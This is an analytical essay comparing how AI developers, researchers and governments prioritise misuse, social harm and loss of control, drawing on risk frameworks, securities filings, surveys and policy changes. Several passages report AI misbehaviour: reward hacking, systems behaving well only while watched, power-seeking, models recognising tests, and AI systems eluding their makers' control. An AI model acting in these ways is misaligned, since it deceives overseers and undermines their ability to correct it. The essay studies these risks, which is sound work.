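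Other developers' frameworks cover different sets of risks. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and left persuasion to other policies. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, in a framework that also covered cyberattacks, automated research and models that might undermine human control. Meta's February 2025 framework best fit the simple claim that companies emphasize misuse, since it covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, divided its August 2025 framework between malicious use and loss of control, and for the latter relied partly on a test of how often a model lies.

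Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so the 2025 texts show the range of approaches rather than the current rules. Biological and chemical weapons were the only danger that all five companies singled out, and none of the companies set a threshold for discrimination or job loss. They disagreed considerably about cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and author type can't explain that disagreement because all five documents came from companies.

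### Research by company staff

Research papers are not written to instruct customers or enforce thresholds, so they give a different view of what companies consider important. Company staff sometimes write broad taxonomies of risk, as those at DeepMind have done, but most of their papers address narrower technical problems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares the research of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six leading US universities. Of the initial 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, 1,178 (about one in eight) concerned safety and reliability.

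Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment (making models behave as intended) and on testing and evaluation before release. Attention to problems that appear after release, such as bias, declined. Strauss and colleagues also found large gaps in research on high-risk uses and effects, including health care, finance, misinformation, and persuasive or addictive features.

This supports the part of the claim about social harm, since companies were paying less attention to bias, but it gives much less support to the part about misuse. Alignment research is closer to loss of control than to misuse, and it also serves a commercial purpose, because the same methods that might stop a model from pursuing its own goals also make a chatbot follow instructions. Testing is ambiguous too, because a pre-release test can measure a model's skill at designing weapons, its honesty, or its arithmetic.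 Sorting these papers by topic is therefore a poor way to find out which harms their authors had in mind.

The other large study, *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), looked at a much wider range of firms over an earlier period. It covers peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022, of which 679,919 came from firms with at least one AI patent and 5,265,419 from 100 leading US universities. The researchers used a trained classifier, keywords and a language model to find papers on responsible AI, a broad term for work on the ethical and social implications of AI.

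Among firms that had published any AI research, 34.5% had published something on responsible AI. Leading firms produced less responsible AI research than conventional AI research. They also produced less of it than leading universities did, though a few firms matched elite universities. Industry papers covered fewer topics, and moral considerations, environmental concerns and ethical consequences appeared less often in their abstracts. The researchers also examined more than 32 million citations from patents to papers and found that companies' patents rarely cited research on responsible AI.

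The 34.5% figure needs careful interpretation, because a firm with few AI papers could easily have none on responsible AI even if it cared about the subject as much as a university did. If 1% of all AI papers concerned responsible AI, a firm that published 20 AI papers would have only an 18% chance of publishing at least one on the subject (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18), while a firm that published 100 would have a 63% chance. Some of the firms without such papers are probably just small. Comparing leading firms with leading universities avoids most of this problem and gives better evidence of a real difference.

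Restricting the sample to peer-reviewed papers also excludes much of what AI developers write, since they often publish research on their own websites. The data end in 2022, before the rapid growth of commercial chatbots. Both studies still find that company researchers pay relatively little attention to social harm, but neither shows that they focus on misuse instead.

### Securities filings

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including a section on risk factors that matter to investors. Investors can sue over important omissions, so the company's lawyers have good reason to include even remote dangers. The filing is an unusual risk framework because the law requires its list of risks and its readers care mainly about the share price.

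Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, has an unusually long discussion of risks. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or 28%. The filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI, had 38 out of more than 250, or at most 15%. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported word counts of 69,800 for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta.

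However, length is a poor measure of how much a company worries about AI. Meta filed in 2012 as Facebook, a social network that then had few AI products. Quantinuum, which came second in the same comparison with 50,400 words, builds quantum computers. The SpaceX comparison is better because both filings are recent, but SpaceX also sells rockets and satellite internet, which carry different risks.

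Anthropic's list of risk factors includes the loss of key staff, cyberattacks, misinformation and malicious users building deadly weapons. It also includes AI systems that take harmful actions "independently and at scale", as Ortutay quotes, and the risk that a serious incident at another developer could hurt Anthropic too. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights a passage on "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The list thus covers both loss of control and misuse, neither of which is a traditional risk factor in this kind of document.

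Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, concluded from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones. He thought Anthropic was playing down the danger to look like a normal business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing said little about risks to everyone else and called for a second prospectus addressed to the public.

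These readings are compatible with the alarmed headlines because the two use different measures of emphasis. The filing goes further than almost any other company's in the risks it mentions, but the existential passages are a small part of a very long list. When Anthropic warns that its models might improve faster than its safety measures, it names incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation as the consequences, which could "adversely affect our business". Harm to an unemployed worker or a person denied a loan by a biased model would appear in such a list mainly because it could lead to lawsuits.

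Anthropic's filing is atypical of its genre because the company is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. An ordinary corporation with the same products could describe the same dangers more briefly.

### One company's documents compared

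Anthropic has published enough documents in different genres that a comparison can separate the effect of the author from the effect of the genre. The table compares five of them. The entries on Anthropic's usage policy come from the 2024 coding, and the others date from July to November 2026.

| Document | Main readers | Misuse | Social harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Customers | Most of the content | Present, as forbidden uses | At most as reckless automation |
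| Responsible Scaling Policy | The public, other developers, regulators | Two of four thresholds, part of a third | No thresholds | One threshold, part of another |
| Risk Report | The public, staff, outside reviewers | Covered, after misalignment | Outside its main scope | First threat discussed, at great length |
| Registration statement | Investors | Listed as a business risk | Little on harm to the public | Listed, with brief existential warnings |
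| Chief executive's essay | The public, lawmakers | Named as a central risk | Not among the two risks he singles out at the start | Named as a central risk |

The Risk Report is the sharpest contrast with the usage policy. Anthropic promises to publish one every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins its analysis with misalignment on page 17 and is still discussing it on page 83. Among other claims, it argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe, undetected misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. A section on limitations lists ways these claims could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

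In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives misuse and loss of control similar prominence. He argues that developers' choices determine the size of the risks, and illustrates this first with cyberattacks and biological weapons, then with the possibility of losing control of a model. Cyberattacks are one of his leading examples of misuse, although Anthropic's own framework sets no threshold for them.

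A coder who read only Anthropic's usage policy would record the company as stressing misuse, while one who read only its Risk Report would record it as stressing loss of control. Each record would describe its document accurately but the company poorly. This comparison can't show whether other companies' documents differ in the same way. Anthropic's founders made AI safety part of its purpose, and many of its staff belong to the safety research community, so its documents probably discuss loss of control more than an average developer's do.

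Documents can describe the same risk differently. In early November 2026 Anthropic amended its registration statement to warn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued on November 6 that Anthropic had already met it. She based her argument on an investigation of Anthropic by her colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

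Three days later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card, which describes a model's tests and risks. In the card, the company judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. On November 10 it amended the registration statement again. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company now considered the threshold met, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are consistent, because the system card covers one model and the filing covers the company's direction. But a customer who read only the system card and an investor who read only the filing would have formed opposite impressions of how close the danger was.

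## Academic work on social harm and safety researchers' work on loss of control

The other two parts of the claim are that academics stress fairness and social harm, and that safety researchers stress loss of control. Both are more accurate about research communities than about employers. Applied to communities, they roughly fit the taxonomies that each one writes, but they poorly describe safety research as a whole, much of which concerns ordinary technical failures.

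### Two research communities

AI ethics researchers mostly study who is harmed by AI systems already in use, whose values those systems serve and who should answer for their mistakes. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its main conferences are FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society).

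AI safety grew out of arguments by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI systems much more capable than people could cause catastrophes, including human extinction. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author was Dario Amodei, turned such worries into technical problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Another was scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems whose work they can't easily check.

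The two communities differ in where they publish. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified papers accepted at major AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. It found 97.1% of safety papers at general technical conferences, compared with 65.8% of ethics papers. Only 63 safety papers appeared at the three ethics venues. These counts omit online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where safety researchers hold much of their debate.

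The two communities can also explain the same failure differently. Suppose a hiring system learns from a company's past decisions and ranks women below equally qualified men. A safety researcher might conclude that the designers chose the wrong objective, because they wanted good employees but trained the system to imitate past choices. An ethics researcher would be more likely to ask why the company favoured men and whether it should automate hiring at all. A better training objective might satisfy the safety researcher, while the ethics researcher might want changes in management or law.

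### Two taxonomies from 2023

The taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, centres on fairness. They define harms as people's adverse experiences of a system and divide them into five kinds, with 20 narrower types. One kind, worse service for some groups, includes the extra effort people make to be understood. They cite research that found speech recognition error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

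None of the 20 types concerns an AI system with goals of its own. One is titled "loss of agency or control", but it means people's control over their own lives. The example is a photo app that distracted someone at work with a picture of their dead mother. Anyone sorting the types by a keyword search for "loss of control" could easily misclassify this one.

The researchers' search terms made a focus on fairness likely. They first searched for phrases such as "algorithmic harm", "allocative harm" (unfair distribution of resources) and "representational harm" (demeaning portrayals of groups), and found 85 articles. They then added 125 sources through citations and other searches, and excluded 38.

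*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, gives the safety community's view. It sorts risks by cause instead of by victim. The four causes are malicious use, competitive races, accidents within organisations, and rogue AIs, meaning systems that pursue goals against human interests.

They describe several ways that people might lose control. A system might exploit flaws in the goal it was given, or its goals might change as it adapts. It might behave well only while people are watching. It might also seek power, and their argument for this has three premises:

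1. Companies and governments will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents.
2. Perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, which will still be attractive to use.
3. Some of the imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over people.

Hendrycks and colleagues call these premises plausible but not certain. The argument depends most on the third, because without it an imperfectly controlled agent might only be unreliable. They defend it by arguing that power and survival are useful for almost any goal, so an agent could seek them without wanting power for its own sake.

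Even so, rogue AIs take up only about a quarter of the paper's main discussion. Malicious use comes first, and the section on AI races is longer than the one on rogue AIs. The paper also covers some social harm, as the table shows.

| Case | Shelby and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Representational harm | No category |
| Stalking with connected devices | Interpersonal harm | No category |
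| Disinformation | Societal harm | Malicious use |
| Mass unemployment | Societal harm | AI race |
| Engineered pandemics | No category | Malicious use |
| AI pursuing its own goals | No category | Rogue AIs |

Some cases could be classed as either social harm or loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss software that used past health costs to estimate which patients needed extra care. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were and identified fewer than half as many of them for extra care as it should have. The paper puts this case under rogue AIs, as an example of a system exploiting a flawed goal. In Shelby and colleagues' scheme, it would be an allocative harm. Allocative harm seems the more natural label, because the problem was the designers' choice of measure rather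 than the software exploiting a loophole.

Both taxonomies fit the claim by research community, though not by employer.

### How rarely the communities work together

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and used keywords, followed by a language model, to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They counted a paper as pure if all its keywords came from one field's list. By this test, 2,874 papers were pure safety, 2,959 were pure ethics and 609, or 9.5%, were mixed.

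They then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They report that 83.1% of links joined two authors from the same community. The figure was lower for each community alone, at 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because a link between communities counts in both communities' totals but only once in the overall total. If the same authors had formed links at random, about half the links would have joined authors from the same community, so the separation is considerable.

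However, the method exaggerates the similarity between co-authors. Roytburg and Miller used the same papers to classify authors and to link them. Two people who write a safety paper together both become more likely to count as safety authors, so some similarity is automatic. The researchers compared their results with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but this doesn't remove the problem. Also, 51% of authors with at least two papers had worked on both subjects.

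The evidence that the communities are far apart in the wider network is weaker. Counting each co-authorship as one step, 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were that close, so ethics researchers were less closely connected to one another than to safety researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities, but this is weak evidence that the connection is unusually fragile because the figure in the shuffled networks was 52.9%.

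The keyword lists also split misuse terms between the fields, with "AI misuse" and "AI weaponization" on the safety list and "deepfakes" and "disinformation" on the ethics list. Comparing the two fields' output therefore can't show which one pays more attention to misuse.

Researchers can work on topics similar to another field's without engaging with its arguments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model rate this engagement from 1 to 4 for their 2026 comparison. An ethics paper about alignment got the lowest score unless it addressed the safety field's positions or that field's relationship to ethics. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified four common attitudes: open confrontation, disengagement, separate coexistence and critical attempts to connect the fields.

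### What safety researchers study

The same pair, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), had already reviewed the content of safety research in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two academic databases and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of 2,783 candidate papers and sorted them into eight types of risk.

The largest group of papers concerned noise and outliers, meaning errors or unusual cases in the data that cause a system to make mistakes. The next two covered poor monitoring, including systems that nobody can interpret, and badly specified requirements. The fourth included conflicts between a system's goals and human preferences, a topic closer to loss of control. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contained the few papers that directly discussed existential risk, along with work on systems that tamper with their own rewards.

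Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research largely continues older engineering traditions, such as aviation safety. Their search terms made this result more likely, because they included variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" is a common word in statistics for methods that tolerate noisy data. They excluded papers that showed no clear need for safe AI, which should have removed some irrelevant work. But they also left out forum posts and most preprints, and their search ended in November 2023, before much of the growth in safety publishing.

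A narrower definition gives the opposite result. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that people often define the field as concerned only or mainly with catastrophes from future AI systems, and argues against drawing such a sharp boundary. The claim that safety researchers stress catastrophe is mostly false under the broad definition but nearly true by definition under the narrow one, because selecting papers that way excludes researchers who don't.

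### What experts believe

Counting documents can't show what people think about subjects they don't write about. A researcher who publishes only on noisy medical images might be very worried about extinction from AI or might consider the idea absurd. Surveying researchers can distinguish these cases and can also show whether sceptics know the arguments they reject.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those contacted. The respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives four of the nine average scores.

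| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, while safety researchers differed sharply from both on catastrophic risk. This suggests that research community matters more than employer. The evidence is weak, though. Only seven safety researchers appear to have answered, since every average for them is a multiple of one-seventh, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

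Field also asked about familiarity with safety concepts. Some 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. People who knew the concept better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The contrast was larger for scalable oversight: 15% of those familiar with it agreed that we can always turn off an AI, compared with 41% of the others.

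Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But concern could easily lead to familiarity instead, since people who worry about catastrophe have more reason to read about it. In a small experiment within the survey, each respondent read one randomly chosen short passage, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article. Opinions barely changed, which is slight evidence against Field's explanation, although five minutes of reading is a weak test.

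None of the nine statements concerned discrimination or other present harms, so the survey can't show whether safety researchers care less about them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about their priorities across a wider set of risks. Among those who reported their type of employer, 102 worked at universities but only nine at frontier AI companies, too few for a reliable comparison.

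### The dispute over priority

The communities also disagree about which risks should come first. Critics of safety research argue that talk of catastrophe diverts money, talent and attention from people AI is already harming, many of them in marginalised groups. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

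*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) bases its case on evidence that job loss and bias are observable, while self-improving AI had not appeared after 60 years of speculation. The second premise is weaker now, because in November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

The case for putting catastrophe first depends on how much could be lost. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, more than almost any present harm. Longtermists, who consider influencing the far future a key moral priority, would also count the generations who would never be born. On this view, a framework that covers only present harms leaves out most of the expected harm.

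This argument depends on the probability, however. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss among people now alive falls to 8,000, and present harms could easily outweigh it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the same point about longtermism, arguing that doubts about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe make other causes relatively more attractive.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply to the critics that society can work on both problems at once, as it does with different diseases. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since diseases compete for research budgets. Their better argument is that the problems overlap. For example, AI surveillance harms people now and could later help make a dictatorship permanent. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that the social and political effects of existing systems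 could worsen other existential risks, even if no AI system escapes control.

Experiments can partly test whether concern about one kind of risk reduces concern about the other. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. The headlines about catastrophic risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms.

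This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, that worrying about one danger makes people forget another. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the experiment does not show what happens in institutions. A legislature has limited time for hearings, even if its members can worry about both dangers.

Publication counts give a rough measure of emphasis in academic research. According to *Whose Safety?*, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers also rose over the same period, from 318 to 1,213, and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. At the technical conferences alone, however, their share fell to 4.2%. Only 30 of the 3,307 safety and ethics papers at the four machine learning venues focused on race.

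These counts can't show whether ethics would have grown faster without the boom in safety research, so the critics could still be right about that. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) still finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems had held steady or grown. Its co-author Risto Uuk has worked for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in that conclusion.

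### A taxonomy that covers both

Uuk also led a review that includes both communities' concerns, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024). Its subject comes from the EU's AI Act, which uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from highly capable general-purpose models. The team selected 86 of 1,781 documents and identified 13 categories of risk. Discrimination and control each have a category, as do the economy, democracy, warfare and harms to non-humans.

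The document is hard to assign to one author type because its eight authors listed affiliations with the Future of Life Institute, Google Research, several universities and other research bodies. They included Peter Slattery of the AI Risk Repository and Kasirzadeh.

The emphasis of Uuk and colleagues' paper is just as hard to judge. Control comes first and warfare last only because the categories are in alphabetical order. About half of the categories are social harms and only one is loss of control. But the paper also lists 50 sources of risk, and at least six of them concern AI systems with goals of their own or too little human oversight, including deceptive alignment, power-seeking and indifference to human values. Only one source, incomplete or biased training data, mentions discriminatory outputs.

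The search terms probably explain much of this mixture. Uuk and colleagues searched for phrases such as "existential risk", "catastrophic harm", "structural risk" and "societal harm", which brought in writers from both communities. A paper about bias in one company's hiring software would have qualified only if it used such a phrase, so the review covers discrimination mainly as a problem for whole societies. Uuk and colleagues also based their categories on a quick reading of the 86 documents and planned more thorough coding, so the list is provisional.

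## Government documents and how their emphasis changes with policy

In statements of principles from 2016 to 2019, public bodies on average stressed growth and jobs more than other sectors did, but countries differed widely. *AIR 2024* found that at most ten of its 45 risk categories appeared in the rules of the EU, the US and China alike. One government can also change its emphasis within months.

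### Four official texts

NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024 as a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, lists 12 risks that generative models create or make worse, including help with weapons, harmful bias and environmental damage. NIST limited the profile to risks that already had some empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from future systems, so it has no category for loss of control. The nearest category, "human-AI configuration", concerns people who rely on a system too much or become emotionally attached to it.

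The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models and specifies four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

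China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 appeared in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It covers technical flaws, risks from the use of AI, and wider effects on society, including unemployment and discrimination. It also warns that AI might escape human control.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is only loosely official. More than 100 independent experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote it for governments and controlled its content. Someone classifying the report could call it a government document based on its sponsor or an academic one based on where most of its authors work.

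| Text | Misuse | Social harm | Loss of control | Economic or security aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST profile | Weapons, cyberattacks, abusive content | Bias, privacy, environment | No category | Trustworthy use of AI by organisations |
| EU code | Three of four specified risks | Developers must consider it, but it is not a specified risk | One of four specified risks | A working single market, uptake of trustworthy AI |
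| China's framework | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime | Discrimination, jobs, dependence on AI | Included | National security, social stability, AI development |
| International report | Crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons | Jobs, human autonomy | Section of its own | None; it makes no policy recommendations |

All four texts cover misuse, but they differ on loss of control and on whether social harm gets equal treatment. This is partly because they have different audiences. The EU code's safety chapter addresses a few developers of very capable models, while NIST's profile is for any organisation that uses generative AI. The texts are also not fully independent, since Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU code.

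Comparisons between countries often measure something other than risk, such as how each country regulates AI. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, analysed EU, US and Chinese documents from 2017 to 2024 and found that binding legislation made up 37.9% of China's mentions of regulatory approaches. That figure is little evidence of which dangers China considers most serious.

The emphasis of these documents can change without a change of government. The first edition of China's framework, from September 2024, already mentioned AI that escapes control, but the second edition made preventing such a loss of control a guiding principle. The first International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition, under the same chair, dropped these as separate topics and concentrated on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

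### The US centre's new remit

A change of government is the closest thing to an experiment on the effect of authorship, because the agency and its type of document can stay the same while its political leadership changes. The main difficulty is that AI changes too. New evidence can easily explain why an agency adds a risk to its list, but it explains less well why an agency removes one, unless the evidence shows that the risk has shrunk or that the agency needs its staff for something more urgent.

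Joe Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023 to study risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI. That June, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The centre stayed within NIST and, according to slides from NIST (2025), became the industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

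Lutnick told the renamed AI Safety Institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. Its stated focus no longer included individual rights.

New evidence could explain some of this. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. The institute had also begun coordinating national security testing across agencies in late 2024, under Biden, so the interest in weapons predated the new mandate.

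Lutnick justified the change by complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, and promising that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He did not cite new findings. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described the change as a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. Carvao is a critic, but this description fits Lutnick's explanation better than the view that the change was a response to evidence. The word "demonstrable" is also an odd reason to leave out discrimination, which researchers had documented in deployed systems for years.

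### The instruction to revise NIST's framework

In July 2025 the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. This is a less direct test of whether a new government changes an official list of risks than it appears, because the framework contained less of this material than the instruction implies. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation.

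The main reference to diversity, equity and inclusion in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) concerns the workforce that manages AI risks. Deleting it would not remove discrimination from the framework, which separately lists fairness, "with their harmful biases managed", among the features of trustworthy systems. A revision that deleted only explicit references would therefore change little, but a broader one could remove the framework's coverage of unequal outcomes and environmental damage. The plan names only the main framework, although NIST's generative AI profile contains much more that could be cut, including whole categories for environmental impacts and the integrity of information.

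NIST says on its website that a revised version is in progress. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) still listed the task in March 2026, and no revised text appears to have come out since. For now, the White House and its own standards agency have published documents with different emphases, and a coder who wanted "the US government's view" would have to choose between them.

The White House also kept some of the concerns it seemed to reject, including biased and misleading output, but with different victims and culprits in mind. The same plan calls for the government to buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It asks CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST's list says these evaluations should look for Communist Party talking points and censorship. NIST is also to consider turning its work on detecting deepfakes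 into a formal guideline. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had made a similar change to an agreement with its research partners, removing AI fairness and adding the reduction of ideological bias.

The plan's stated reason for these changes is free speech, not a finding that misinformation or discrimination had become rarer. One can reasonably argue that a standards agency should not help decide what is true, but that argument is about the proper role of government and does not depend on the size of the risk.

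In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the plan's acknowledgement that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks.

### The shift to cyberattacks in 2026

A year later the same administration narrowed its focus again. Executive Order 14409, reproduced in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to strengthen their computer systems, set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. It also creates a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Models above a certain threshold become "covered frontier models", whose developers can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

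The order has no threshold for biological or chemical weapons, although both were in CAISI's 2025 remit, and it does not mention discrimination or loss of control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack. The government's economic aims are just as clear in the order, which begins by praising the AI industry and rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", and rules out using the new process to create mandatory licences.

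*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) presents the order as a sharp change in policy. The president and governing party had not changed since 2025, so neither can explain the shift. New evidence is a much more plausible explanation. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to carry out most of an espionage campaign with little human help. The order cites only "new national security considerations" and gives no specific evidence, so the link between new evidence and the shift remains an inference.

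Loss of control seems to have entered the administration's agenda in a similar way. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems that eluded their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary agreement, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Official emphasis has become harder to measure because the government publishes less. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of leading models. By November the centre had no permanent head, and former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared political influence over the centre's findings, while others thought closer ties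 to the president might bring it more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the voluntary testing framework the White House finalised in August is not public either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the head of the National Security Agency both helps to set the classified threshold and decides which models meet it, without outside validation. Outside readers can see that cyberattacks matter to the government, but not how dangerous a model must be before the government acts.

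Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that a September order told all federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A draft taxonomy of attacks on "Super Intelligence (SI)" systems, which NIST (2026) issued in November, covers the ordinary security of AI agents. A keyword search for "superintelligence" would now greatly overstate interest in loss of control, because most matches would reflect only the change in terminology.

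### The UK's change from safety to security

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under a Conservative government. The founding paper set four priorities for evaluation: capabilities useful for weapons and cyberattacks, impacts on society, the security of AI systems themselves, and loss of control. Labour won the July 2024 election, and in February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

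The government announced that the institute would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change.

The UK's AI Safety Institute largely kept its work on loss of control after it was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its research agenda of May 2025 still included the subject, and in July it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. It also continued to study how AI systems influence people. The new name therefore exaggerates the change, and someone who judged the institute's priorities only from the announcement of the renaming would wrongly conclude that it had given up everything except misuse.

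The evidence available at the time supported the decision to do more on security, but not the decision to leave out bias. The first International AI Safety Report, published two weeks earlier, described growing capabilities in biology and cyberattacks, but it also had a section on bias and did not present the problem as solved. A better defence of the omission is division of labour, since the UK already has regulators for equality and data protection, and few other public bodies could test whether frontier models could help with weapons.

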